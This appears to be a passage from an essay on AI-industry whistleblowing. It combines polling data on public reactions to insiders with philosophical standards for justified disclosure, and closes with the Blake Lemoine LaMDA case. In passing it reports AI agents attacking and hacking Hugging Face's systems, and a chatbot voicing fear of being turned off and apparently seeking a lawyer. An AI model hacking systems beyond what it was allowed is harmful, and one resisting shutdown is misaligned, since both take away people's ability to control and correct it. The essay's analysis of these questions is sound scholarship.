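People who can't verify an insider's claims may judge whether they are true by what the insider risked to disclose them. Michael Joseph, a political scientist then at Yale, designed an experiment to test whether the public reasons this way (Joseph 2018, in *National Security Whistleblowing*). He planned to recruit 300 Americans online and split them into three groups. One would read that the government consistently prosecutes people who leak classified information, with examples of prison sentences. Another would read that prosecution is very difficult, with examples of leakers who went free. The third would read about historical whistleblowers without learning what happened to them. Everyone would then estimate what percentage of whistleblowers tell the truth.

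Joseph predicted that people would trust whistleblowers more if they thought the punishment was harsh. Suppose an official who has seen a real abuse would accept a loss of up to 8 units to expose it, while someone inventing a story for attention would accept up to 3. If the penalty is 1, both will speak, and the public can't tell them apart. If it is 5, only the honest official will speak, so the public can believe the disclosure. If it is 10, neither will speak, and the abuse stays hidden. Joseph also predicted that people who expected harsh punishment would suspect that more abuses go unreported.

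The public registration gives no results. It also appears to contain an error, because the formula for the main test predicts that the harsh-punishment group will trust whistleblowers less, which is the opposite of the written prediction.

Joseph, Poznansky and Spaniel (2019), in *National Security Whistleblower Reform is a Sticky Wicket*, used the same reasoning to explain why Congress keeps failing to protect intelligence whistleblowers. If investigators can't see the secrets, they can't separate honest claims from false ones, and protection would encourage both. The argument has less force for company secrets, since an inspector or a court can usually demand the records. The penalty for disclosing also screens out only liars, because a sincere insider who has misunderstood a test result would accept it as readily as one who is right.

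If the public does reason this way, Daniel Kokotajlo gained credibility by risking most of what he owned. Axios's unnamed sources, who took care to risk less, should have found it harder to persuade people. Better legal protection would then have a small drawback for insiders, because speaking out would prove less about them. That drawback seems worth accepting for most of them, and documents are better proof than personal sacrifice anyway.

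Joseph's experiment varies only the punishment, and all the groups read about classified information. Waytz and colleagues don't vary secrecy. Neither design can show whether people forgive an insider more readily for disclosing a trade secret than a military one, or whether they mind if the insider gets a reward, holds a grudge or calls a reporter.

### How people can hold both opinions

In the Marist poll, 86% of adults wanted stronger protection for federal whistleblowers, and in Pew's 2013 poll, 54% wanted a criminal case against the NSA leaker. If opinion had been the same in both years, at least 40% of Americans would have held both views. A person can hold both consistently, because Marist described someone reporting fraud and Pew described someone releasing classified information to the press.

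Many people also judge leaking a secret differently from publishing it. In YouGov's 2019 poll, half of Americans said the press should be allowed to publish government secrets obtained through ordinary reporting, but only one in five opposed prosecuting the people who leak them. So at least 30% would let the press publish a secret without opposing the prosecution of whoever leaked it. If the same holds for companies, some readers would be glad to know what Axios's sources said and would still accept their dismissal.

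The amount disclosed may also affect public opinion. The legal scholar Kwoka distinguishes "whistleblower leaks", which target a particular abuse, from "deluge leaks" like Snowden's, which release a mass of material. Someone could approve of revealing the phone programme but object to everything else he took. A pollster who asks for one opinion of "the leaks" makes that person combine both views in a single answer.

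Supporting protection is also easy for respondents, because they can agree that honest people shouldn't suffer without deciding whom to believe, as they must when judging Snowden or Korbak. The 86% is therefore good evidence that a politician can safely vote for a whistleblower bill, but poor evidence that the public will side with the next insider who needs one.

### What pollsters haven't asked about AI insiders

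Pollsters ask often about AI but seem to have asked very little about the people who warn about it. The main topics of a national poll by Quinnipiac University (2026) that March were trust in AI, the pace of its development, and its use in work, politics and the military. No published poll appears to have asked Americans whether they believe OpenAI or the three researchers it dismissed, or whether Jacob Coxon's warning made them think better or worse of him. Nor do pollsters seem to have asked whether:

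- the law should protect an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law;
- an insider may give a company's trade secrets to an official, to an outside evaluator such as METR, or to a reporter;
- a company may take back shares from a former employee who criticises it;
- a reward would make an insider less believable.

The older polls are a poor guide to opinion of AI insiders. Marist asked about fraud, which most people agree is wrong, while many AI insiders warn about lawful conduct. The Snowden polls were about a man who had leaked state secrets and fled, while most AI insiders have stayed to testify or give interviews. Opinion of AI insiders may fall somewhere between the two, with young people more sympathetic, but this is a guess.

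A short experiment inside an ordinary poll would do better. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, could read about an engineer who gave test results to a regulator, and the other half about an engineer who gave the same results to a newspaper. About 800 people would be enough to reliably detect a difference of ten percentage points. The same 800 could also be split at random by whether the story says the results were a trade secret, and again by whether it says the company had broken a law. The most likely sponsors are campaign groups and AI companies, so the pollster should publish the full wording with the results.

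## Do disclosures change how dangerous people think a technology is?

Pollsters have asked for years how harmful people think AI, social media and cigarettes are. The answers could show whether a disclosure makes people more afraid of a product, but they are hard to interpret because insiders tend to speak up when the product is already in the news for other reasons.

### What would show an effect

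The best evidence would come from surveys that asked similar people an identically worded question shortly before and after a disclosure, with no other large event in between. The surveys would also include a comparison group, such as people who never heard about the disclosure.

Suppose the share of people who called a product dangerous rose from 50% before a disclosure to 58% after it among those who heard about the disclosure, and from 48% to 53% among those who didn't. The disclosure then added about three points, and the other five came from something else that worried both groups. Two polls of 1,000 people each can differ by about four points through chance alone, so an effect this small would be easy to miss.

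### Facebook before and after Haugen

The Wall Street Journal began publishing Frances Haugen's documents on 13 September 2021. No pollster seems to have asked Americans the same question about Facebook's harm just before and just after that date. In the nearest pair of polls, 64% told Pew in July 2020 that social media had a mostly negative effect on the way things were going in the country, and 76% told CNN in November 2021 that Facebook made American society worse. The 12-point difference is not a reliable measure of the disclosures' effect, because Pew asked about social media in general and CNN about one company, which many people may already have liked less than its rivals.

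Pew did repeat a question about regulation. In April 2021, 56% of Americans wanted more government regulation of major technology companies, and a year later 44% did. Arguments after the Capitol riot and Donald Trump's removal from social media platforms probably inflated the 2021 figure, since only 47% had wanted more regulation in June 2020. The 2022 interviews also began in the week that Twitter's board accepted Elon Musk's offer to buy the company. This comparison therefore fails the test too, but the decline makes it unlikely that Haugen caused a large, lasting rise in demand for regulation.

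The clearest change was among teenagers. In Pew surveys, the share of Americans aged 13 to 17 who said social media had a mostly negative effect on people their age rose from 24% in spring 2018 to 32% in spring 2022 and 48% in autumn 2024. Haugen spoke out between the 2018 and 2022 surveys, but the pandemic also began in that period, and most of the rise came after 2022. By autumn 2024, the Surgeon General had issued an advisory about young people and social media, 33 states had sued Meta, and the psychologist Jonathan Haidt had published a bestseller blaming phones for teenagers' unhappiness. Haugen may have contributed indirectly, since her documents probably prompted the states' investigation.

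People kept using Facebook after Haugen's disclosures. The company counted 196 million daily users in the United States and Canada in the third quarter of 2021, 195 million in the fourth, and 196 million in the first quarter of 2022. Its shares fell about 5% on 4 October 2021, the day after Haugen appeared on television, but the Nasdaq index also fell about 2% that day, and a fault took Facebook offline for about six hours. The shares fell 26% in one day in February 2022, after the company forecast weak revenue and blamed Apple's new privacy settings and competition from TikTok.

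### Tobacco and the industry's own papers

Gallup has asked Americans since the 1950s whether smoking is one of the causes of lung cancer. The share who said yes rose from 41% in 1954 to 71% in 1969, 81% in 1977 and 94% in 1990. In 1999 it was 92%.

The best-known tobacco insiders came forward after nearly everyone had accepted that smoking was dangerous. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, secretly copied thousands of pages of the company's papers, which reached the press and the researcher Stanton Glantz in 1994. They included a 1963 memo in which the company's top lawyer wrote that it was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". Jeffrey Wigand, the company's former head of research, gave a television interview that CBS broadcast in February 1996. Both disclosures came too late to have caused the rise between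 1954 and 1990 in public belief that smoking is dangerous, which followed decades of medical research and the Surgeon General's 1964 report.

Williams and Wigand mainly gave people evidence of what the tobacco companies had known and hidden. Even that contribution is hard to separate from that of the courts. Minnesota's lawsuit forced the industry to hand over tens of millions of pages, far more than Williams copied. But his pages came first and showed lawyers what kind of documents to look for. In November 1998, 46 states reached a settlement with the largest companies.

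The disclosures also had no obvious effect on smoking. The share of final-year high school students who had smoked in the past month rose from 31% in 1994 to nearly 37% in 1997. It fell to about 27% by 2002, but cigarette makers had raised prices sharply after the settlement.

Better evidence comes from "truth", an advertising campaign that began in 2000 with settlement money and told teenagers how the tobacco industry had deceived people. *Evidence of a Dose-Response Relationship Between "truth" Antismoking Ads and Youth Smoking Prevalence* (Farrelly and colleagues, 2005) compared parts of the country that saw the advertisements far more often than others. Smoking among school students fell from 25.3% to 18.0% between 1999 and 2002, and the paper estimated that the campaign accounted for about 22% of that fall, or about 1.6 percentage points. The result shows that evidence of what an industry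 hid can change behaviour when the people most at risk hear it repeatedly for years, which is far more exposure than a single television interview provides.

### What the AI polls show

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) has the longest series, which tracks the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Anadolu Agency's *Young Americans increasingly wary of AI* (2026) and Tynes, in *Pew*, add earlier figures for people under 30. Gallup (2026), with Bentley University, asks whether AI does more harm than good. Quinnipiac University asks a similar question about people's daily lives, and HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* gives the change over a year. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports how many registered voters are extremely or very worried.

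| | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited, all adults (Pew Research Center) | 37% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| More concerned than excited, under 30 (Pew Research Center) | 31% | | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| More harm than good (Gallup) | | 40% | | 31% | 39% |
| More harm than good in daily life (HotHardware) | | | | 44% | 55% |
| Extremely or very worried (Fox News) | | 56% | | 63% | |

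The OpenAI disclosures of 2024 meet more of the test's conditions than any later ones, because Pew surveyed people in the summer before Kokotajlo and his colleagues published their letter and again two months after it. The share who were concerned went from 52% to 51%. Gallup's figure was also lower in 2025 than in 2023. Most Americans had probably never heard of the letter, and if it did frighten the public, the effect was either too small to detect or offset by something reassuring.

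Concern rose before the best-known disclosures of 2026. Quinnipiac had recorded its 11-point increase by March, and Fox interviewed voters in December 2025, so neither Jacob Coxon's resignation nor the July attack on Hugging Face can explain those results.

Three pollsters also asked Americans in 2026 whether AI is moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63% thought so in February, and YouGov (2026) found 65% at the turn of May and June. In October, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found 64%, with 27% calling the pace about right, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The share was therefore almost two-thirds both before and after the summer's incidents and warnings.

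The match may be partly accidental. In February, 16% of Pew's respondents weren't sure, while the October figures leave almost no room for that answer. Excluding those who weren't sure, 75% of the February respondents thought AI was moving too fast. Concern didn't necessarily fall by October, though, because people with no firm opinion may well choose "about right" when pressed. The polls can't rule out a change of several points in either direction, but they show no sign of the jump that a reader of September's headlines might expect.

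Other polls from the same weeks suggest that concern about AI rose. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) used interviews from 18–21 September. YouGov also reported growing worry in Britain after a week of warnings about AI, in *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. People may have become more afraid of AI without changing their minds about its speed, since most already thought it was moving too fast.

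### Why the insiders' share can't be read off

Even if concern did jump in September, many other things could have caused it.

| 2026 | Insiders | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| July | More than 1,100 employees sign "Pacing the Frontier" | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| August | No major public disclosure | Pew reports that 71% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs |
| September | Coxon resigns; the press reports that OpenAI ignored two employees' warnings | Amodei, Altman and Musk call for slower development; Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar propose a ban on superintelligence |
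| October | Coxon testifies in New York; three fired OpenAI researchers publish their letter | Candidates argue about data centres and energy prices |
| November | Two dozen unnamed sources speak to Axios | Midterm elections; Nvidia scandal |

A poll by Public First for Politico cannot isolate the effect of Coxon's warning on public opinion. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% of Americans thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The interviews took place on 13–15 September, a week after Coxon resigned and a few days after Amodei, his former chief executive, called for a slowdown. No earlier poll included the same question, and even if one had, a comparison would show only the combined effect of the two warnings.

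In the ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll that October, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of it eliminating many jobs and 33% of it causing human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Coxon and his colleagues had warned mostly about losing control of AI, whereas OpenAI's agents had actually hacked computer systems. The results fit the idea that an incident frightens more people than a warning does, though people may simply find hacking easier to imagine.

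Fear of job losses is probably the strongest rival explanation for the rise in concern about AI. Concern among people under 30 rose eight points between 2024 and 2025 and another eight by June 2026, before most of the year's disclosures. Over the same two years, the share of that group who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73%. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that people who thought AI would take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, mentioned *The Terminator* to the Associated Press but said his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

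Liberals and conservatives heard much the same warnings about AI, but only liberals became more concerned. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If the warnings had convinced people by their content alone, conservatives should have become more concerned too. But conservatives may have heard them less often or trusted the messengers less, so the comparison doesn't show that insiders had no effect on liberals. It suggests that any effect depended heavily on which politicians took up the cause, with Trump dismissing the danger and Sanders proposing a ban.

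The November exit polls provide even less evidence. In NBC's poll, 23% of voters called the issue "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called it a major factor. Crowell & Moring describe the issue as AI and data centres, while Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, describe it as data centres alone. Either way, someone angry about electricity bills and someone afraid of rogue AI could give the same answer. In the same poll, 76% said they would oppose a data centre in their community, which people can reasonably do for reasons unrelated to safety testing.

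Future polls could measure the effect of disclosures better at little cost. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked the same questions about AI in February–March and again in June–July, so a third round would give a fair before-and-after comparison for the autumn. A pollster who interviews a few hundred people every day could make a closer comparison, between people interviewed in the two days before a disclosure and those interviewed in the two days after.

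### Experiments with warnings

Experimenters can randomly assign who reads a warning, which separates the warning's effect from the effects of other events. No published experiment appears to have compared an AI warning from an insider with the same warning from a company or an independent scientist. The closest studies tested one part of that question.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments in which a total of 10,800 people read news headlines about AI. Some headlines warned that AI could cause a catastrophe, some described its present harms, and others described its benefits. People who read about catastrophe became more concerned about catastrophic risks. Their worries about present harms, which were greater to begin with, did not shrink. So warnings like Coxon's can change how dangerous people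 think AI is, at least for a few minutes after they read a headline.

Independent scientists have a small but measurable effect on what people believe. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg et al., 2022) combined 43 experiments in which people learned that scientists agree about something, mostly climate change. For climate change, a single message raised people's estimates of how far scientists agree by 0.55 standard deviations, but strengthened their own belief in the facts by only 0.12. An effect of 0.12 would move the share of people calling a product dangerous from 50% to about 55%. Warnings about AI may have a smaller effect, because AI experts disagree about the danger.

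In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), Hovland and Weiss gave students the same articles attributed to either trusted or distrusted sources. For example, they attributed an article on whether an atomic submarine was practicable to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across all topics, the net share of readers who moved towards the article's conclusion was about 23% for trusted sources and about 7% for distrusted ones. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, apparently because readers remembered the argument but no longer connected it with its source. Whether the first report of a danger names an insider may therefore matter less than insiders hope or companies fear.

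Speakers also tend to be more persuasive when they argue against their own apparent interest. Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) found this in *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change*, using a speech about a company's pollution. The same effect should help employees who criticise their employer, and chief executives who say their own product is dangerous, unless listeners suspect that the executives gain from saying it.

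A direct test would give four groups the same warning about the same model, attributed to an engineer who had resigned, the company's chief executive, a university scientist or nobody. Detecting differences of five points would require about 1,600 people in each group. That is more than most pollsters interview, which may help explain why nobody has run the test.

### Does worry make insiders easier to believe?

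People's existing beliefs about how dangerous a technology is could also affect how they respond to a disclosure. Suppose one listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a company is hiding a serious danger, and another thinks 50%. Both believe that an insider is twice as likely to give a warning if the danger is real. After hearing a warning, the first should raise her estimate to 18% and the second to 67%. The second listener's estimate rises about twice as much, and she is also more likely to tell a pollster that she believes the insider.

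Facebook fits this pattern, since about as many Americans believed Haugen as thought Facebook harmed people's mental health. AI partly fits it. Coxon disclosed less than Kokotajlo had in 2024, yet within a month the New York City Council had summoned the largest AI companies to answer questions about the danger Coxon described. Americans were more worried about AI by then than in 2024, though the council also had the Hugging Face attack to ask about.

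Politicians have reason to follow public opinion. Nazzaro and Frazin describe how Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had wanted his state to be the "epicenter of AI development", announced a halt to data centre permits as opposition grew, but he still lost his seat. Public concern about AI may also help insiders. Scott Wiener, elected to Congress in November, has included AI whistleblower protections in his plans, according to Crowell & Moring. Members of Congress who might have ignored a complaint about an unmonitored model in 2024 can now expect voters to care about it.

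A researcher would have to interview the same people repeatedly to tell whether worry leads people to believe insiders or believing insiders makes people worry. Worry would be producing belief if people who were already worried in June later believed Coxon, and those who believed him were no more worried by December than others who had started out equally worried. The opposite pattern would mean that insiders were changing minds. The 2026 polls used different respondents each time, so they can't show either pattern.

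### Are the warnings advertising?

Critics responded to the Anthropic insiders' warnings in September by saying that fear helps sell AI. In *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021), the historian Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a technology's advertised powers and then warns about them. Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and their co-authors objected in 2023 that talk of an AI apocalypse distracts from the harm companies are already doing. Gebru and Mitchell had both lost their jobs at Google, so insiders also disagree about such warnings.

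In an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, reading about catastrophe didn't make people care less about present harms, which counts against the claim that such warnings draw attention away from those harms. But an experiment with a few headlines can't show how years of coverage affect the priorities of newspapers or legislators.

The claim about sales is harder to dismiss, because fear doesn't seem to put customers off. Tynes reports that about half of American adults now use AI chatbots, up from a third two years earlier. In the October poll for ABC News, 57% called AI bad for society and 50% called it good for them personally. Facebook's users also stayed after Haugen's disclosures. Warnings could therefore give a company a reputation for powerful technology without driving away many customers.

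The fear has hurt the industry politically, though. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that only 27% trust businesses to use AI responsibly. In November, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, which the companies need to train their models. Voters had other reasons too, but a firm that tried to win public support by scaring people would have gained little of it. Scaring people might still impress investors, but outsiders can't easily measure that because OpenAI and Anthropic have no long record of daily share prices.

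Whether a warning works as publicity depends largely on what it describes. Coxon said that AI could escape human control, which makes the technology sound powerful whatever he intended, although he also asked for a temporary ban on improving it. Kokotajlo said that Microsoft had skipped a safety review in India, and the two OpenAI employees said that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models. Those complaints hardly work as publicity, because they make the companies look careless without making their products look better.

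## By what standards can a disclosure be called justified?

A warning's effect on public fear or product sales doesn't settle whether the insider was right to give it. Philosophers of business ethics have worked on that question since about 1980, mostly with engineers in mind. They concentrate on public disclosures, in which the insider usually breaks a confidence and may hurt innocent colleagues. Boot (2022) observes in *Whistleblowing, ethics of* that these are also the cases in which people tend to call the insider either a traitor or a hero.

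### De George's conditions

In 1981, the American philosopher Richard De George published the standard that many textbooks still teach. His example was the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire in a rear-end collision. Ford's engineers knew this from crash tests, and some critics thought they should have told the public. De George disagreed. He thought writers on engineering had begun to treat heroism as an ordinary duty, and that nobody can expect engineers to risk their jobs whenever a manager overrules them on safety.

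Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, reproduces his wording. Engineers may go public if:

1. the product will do "serious and considerable" harm;
2. they have told their superiors;
3. they got no satisfaction there and have used up the channels inside the company, including the board.

They have a duty to go public only if, in addition:

4. they have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that they are right and the company is wrong;
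5. they have strong evidence that going public will in fact prevent the harm.

Reporting a suspected fault internally first gives the company a chance to fix it and better-informed colleagues a chance to show the engineer that it doesn't exist. The conditions on evidence and success protect the engineer from having to give up a career for a warning that nobody would believe or that would come too late.

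Taken literally, DeGeorge's list has some odd results. An engineer may go public without any documents, because the list requires evidence only for a duty to disclose. The permission also depends on whether the product really will do harm, which the engineer may not know until afterwards. A later paper, *Ethics and the organizational person: Revisiting DeGeorge*, argues that several critics misread him but finds a serious logical problem they had missed. It still defends the spirit of his approach, because questions like this one seldom have a complete set of necessary and sufficient conditions.

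### Davis and complicity

In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, Davis (1996) argued that De George's kind of theory doesn't fit what real whistleblowers do. His test case was Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that built the booster rockets for the space shuttle Challenger. On the evening before the launch in January 1986, Boisjoly warned that cold weather could stop the boosters' rubber seals from working. His managers overruled him. The shuttle broke apart the next day, killing all seven people aboard, and Boisjoly later told a presidential commission what had happened.

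By then Boisjoly couldn't prevent those deaths. Davis thought he could at most prevent a false official record, which is a wrong but hardly a harm in the ordinary sense. Davis also objected that De George's theory treats disclosure like helping a stranger, which people must do only when it requires fairly little sacrifice, yet whistleblowers often lose their careers. Whistleblowers also rarely stop the harm they report, he added, so a duty that depends on success would almost never apply.

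Under Davis's alternative standard, insiders have a duty to disclose when they belong to an organisation voluntarily, learned of a serious wrong through their work for it, and would contribute to that wrong by keeping quiet. They must have good grounds for believing this and be correct, but they don't need any prospect of success. Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* quotes his view that the obligation derives "from complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm".

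Christopher Wylie's case shows what Davis added. Wylie had worked for Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, and claimed to have come up with the idea of harvesting roughly 50 million Facebook profiles to target political advertisements. He told the press in 2018, long after the 2016 election, and Katyal notes that he risked liability under his non-disclosure agreement. De George's condition about preventing harm fits the case poorly because much of the harm was past. Under Davis's standard, Wylie owed the public an account because he had helped cause that harm.

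The complicity theory is weak because it gives no duty to people who had no part in the wrong. If a cleaner at an engineering firm finds a report that a bridge is about to collapse, most people would say she must tell someone, though she did nothing to cause the danger. Davis may also have dismissed harm prevention too quickly as a justification in Boisjoly's case. NASA redesigned the boosters' joints before it flew another shuttle, and the evidence given to the commission helped show why the redesign was needed. An insider can have both complicity and the prevention of harm as reasons to speak, and an AI researcher who trained a dangerous model usually will.

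Complicity also comes in degrees. *Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption* (2024) makes this point about officeholders, whose power to stop a wrong varies. By the same reasoning, an executive who approves an untested model has a stronger duty to own up than a junior engineer who wrote some of its code.

### Do employees owe a company loyalty?

In 1971 James Roche, the chairman of General Motors, complained that enemies of business were encouraging employees to be disloyal, and he listed whistleblowing alongside industrial espionage. Uys and Senekal (2008) describe the underlying conflict in *Morality of principle versus morality of loyalty*. People can be loyal only to other people or groups, so an employee who acts on a principle may have to act against the group.

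The philosopher Ronald Duska denied that whistleblowing conflicts with loyalty to a company, because he thought nobody can owe a company loyalty. *Loyalty in business?* (2002) sets out his two premises, that loyalty belongs only in relationships that demand self-sacrifice without expectation of reward, and that employment isn't one of them. A parent gives up sleep for a child without expecting payment, whereas an employee works for a salary and a company lays people off when it needs to. On this view, as Oxford University Press summarises it, the real conflict is between what whistleblowers owe society and what they owe themselves when they can expect reprisals.

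Duska's premise about employment is too strong. Some people do take lower pay or work unpaid weekends because they believe in what their employer is doing, and Jacob Coxon moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. But such people are mostly loyal to a purpose, and they may feel that the company betrayed that purpose first. Duska's conclusion is therefore stronger than his argument for it. Nobody has given a good reason why an employee's loyalty should extend to hiding a serious danger from the people it threatens.

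Larmer, a philosopher at the University of New Brunswick, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument, holding that whistleblowing is entirely compatible with loyalty. Someone who stops a friend from driving drunk is being a good friend. The analogy works well when managers don't know about a fault or will be grateful later. It is harder to apply when they know all about the fault and have decided to go ahead.

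Even if Duska is right that companies don't deserve loyalty, insiders still have two obligations. One is to their colleagues, who can deserve loyalty because they are people. Joshua Achiam's complaint in 2024 that the "Right to Warn" signatories were damaging trust among laboratory staff concerned this obligation. The other is the ordinary duty to keep a promise, such as a non-disclosure agreement. Something more serious can justify breaking a promise, but an insider who breaks one over a minor complaint has done something wrong. Lewis (2011), in *Whistleblowing in a changing legal climate*, adds that employment protection for whistleblowers should change how people think of loyalty at work. If the law protects a report, an employer can't reasonably treat making it as a betrayal.

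### Should going public be a last resort?

De George's engineers go public only after everything else has failed. In *Theories of whistleblowing*, the political philosophers Ceva and Bocchiola (2019) call this the "Extrema Ratio", or last-resort, view. They contrast it with a "Deontic" view, under which reporting is an ordinary duty of people who hold roles in an organisation. Because these roles depend on one another, one person's abuse of a role makes the whole organisation work badly, and its members owe one another an account of what they do. On this view, a tester who reports a skipped review is doing her job, as an accountant is when she reports a missing receipt. Their book *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?* (2018) treats disclosure as praiseworthy when it is one person's act of dissent, and as a duty only when it is part of how an institution holds itself to account.

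Bocchiola and Ceva, in *Whistleblowing, or the resistance to institutional wrongdoing from within*, want to entrust oversight primarily to an institution's own members. This approach makes reporting more routine, but it does little to justify going to the press. Ceva and Mokrosinska (2020) question the popular idea that the news media, as a watchdog, are the natural place to take a disclosure.

Jing, in *Speaking Truth to Power?*, objects that the organisational view assumes organisations are already open and work well, which is not true of intelligence agencies, for example. AI developers fall somewhere in between. They publish safety policies and run hotlines, but keep their designs and many of their test results secret. Once the internal system has stopped working, the insider must again decide alone, and the last-resort view is a better guide.

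The argument for going public sooner depends mostly on whether anyone else can act. An insider has little reason to report to an official who has neither the will nor the power to stop the wrong. Wiblin argues that AI is moving so fast that there often won't be time to wait for governments, so staff should object loudly and sometimes in public. That argument is strong when a company will release a dangerous model within days. It is weaker for concerns about a company's general direction, because staff can spend a month complaining internally and still go public afterward.

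### A danger that is uncertain but catastrophic

The night before the launch, Boisjoly could not have proved that Challenger would break apart. He had evidence that cold made the seals less reliable, and the shuttle had never flown in weather that cold. If he had called a television station, he would have failed De George's condition that the harm "will be done", and probably the conditions on evidence and success too. He also would not have had time to reach the board first.

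De George's conditions are flawed here. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model's flaw will kill 10,000 people, and a 20% chance that publicity will make the company fix it. Disclosure then saves 100 lives on average (0.05 × 0.2 × 10,000), even though the harm is unlikely and the disclosure will probably fail. The conditions make more sense if they refer to a serious risk of harm and require less proof as the possible harm grows. Davis's theory handles such cases more easily, because exposing people to a large risk without their consent can itself be the wrong the insider takes part in.

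But the same arithmetic could justify almost any disclosure. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people also comes to 8,000 deaths on average, and an anxious employee can always think of a risk that small. So the probability has to rest on evidence that other people could check, such as a failed test. Coxon's forecast that humanity would probably lose control of AI didn't meet that requirement. But he revealed no secrets, and a warning that breaks no confidence needs much less justification than a leaked document.

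Laws tend to be stricter than this about probability. British law, for instance, protects a warning about safety only if the worker has reason to think harm is likely. Wiblin saw a similar problem in the draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated, which would have let the government stop a model only if the risk was "present or impending". He couldn't tell whether a credible 10% chance of human extinction within a year would qualify.

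### A danger that breaks no law

De George does not mention the law in any of his conditions. His example was a car whose fuel tank met the federal safety rules in force when Ford designed it. Disclosing a risk that breaks no law can therefore meet all of his conditions, and it meets Davis's as well if the company is acting recklessly. In such cases the legal standard should yield to theirs, as it has begun to do in California.

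It is harder to say how serious a lawful practice must be to justify disclosure. The ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers considered a mild case, in which an engineer complained about poor plans and wasted public money on a defence contract but nobody's safety was at stake. It decided that he had a right to pursue the matter as a question of personal conscience, but no duty to do so. That seems a sensible result for many complaints at AI companies too. For example, an employee who thinks a chatbot wastes users' time may say so, but shouldn't copy confidential files to prove it.

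### Evidence that is itself dangerous

A tester who has transcripts of a model explaining how to make a biological weapon has the documents De George wanted. But publishing them in full would not meet his condition about preventing harm, because it would spread the instructions and cause some of the harm she fears.

The insider has to change what she discloses here, but she may not have to stay silent. De George required engineers to *have* convincing evidence but didn't require them to publish it. She can give the transcripts to an official or a trusted evaluator and tell the public only that the model failed. That falls short of the standard in *A justification of whistleblowing* (2017), which requires a justified disclosure to be informative, truthful and supported by evidence. It seems better to relax the evidence requirement than to publish the transcripts, provided that someone competent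 and independent has seen them.

An insider should also distrust her own judgement about what is safe to publish. If twenty testers know the same method, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that publishing it would be harmless, the chance that at least one of them publishes it is about 88%. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. The remedy is to consult others who know the facts, which is difficult in a company that treats such conversations as leaks.

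### Blake Lemoine

Blake Lemoine worked in Google's Responsible AI group, where he tested chatbots built on a language model called LaMDA for hate speech and similar faults. His conversations with them persuaded him that LaMDA was sentient, or able to feel. According to *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, he gave Google transcripts of nine conversations, including one in which the chatbot expressed a fear of being turned off. After a vice president and the head of responsible innovation rejected his claim, he took it to the Washington Post. Google told the newspaper there was "no evidence that LaMDA was sentient (and lots of evidence against it)", as Fortune (2022) reported.

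Google put Blake Lemoine on leave in June 2022 for breaching confidentiality, reportedly in part because he had hired a lawyer for its chatbot, LaMDA. In *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (Lodewick, 2022), he replied that LaMDA had asked for a lawyer and he had only made the introduction. Google dismissed him in July, calling his claims "wholly unfounded" (ABC7) and saying he had "persistently" broken policies on data security and product information (Washington Examiner, *Google fires software engineer who claimed LaMDA AI chatbot is sentient*).

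Nobody seems to doubt that Lemoine was sincere, and he went to senior people first, but his disclosure does not meet the standard of evidence. A program trained on enormous amounts of human writing will produce sentences about fearing death whether or not it feels anything, so the transcripts could hardly show whether LaMDA was sentient. Lemoine had no duty to disclose under Davis's theory either, because that duty requires a true and well-grounded belief. Scientists have no agreed test for sentience and can't prove that LaMDA lacked it, but the person making a public accusation has to supply the grounds for it.

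Lemoine's case exposes a gap in De George's standard. In the later version that TU Delft teaches, the harm must fall on the public, meaning users, bystanders or people at large. That would rule out Lemoine's complaint even if he had been right, since the supposed victim was the product. Most people would defend a laboratory worker who exposes cruelty to animals, but the condition would rule out that disclosure too. It should cover harm to any being if there is good reason to think that being can suffer. Lemoine's complaint would still have failed, because he didn't have good reason to think the product could suffer.

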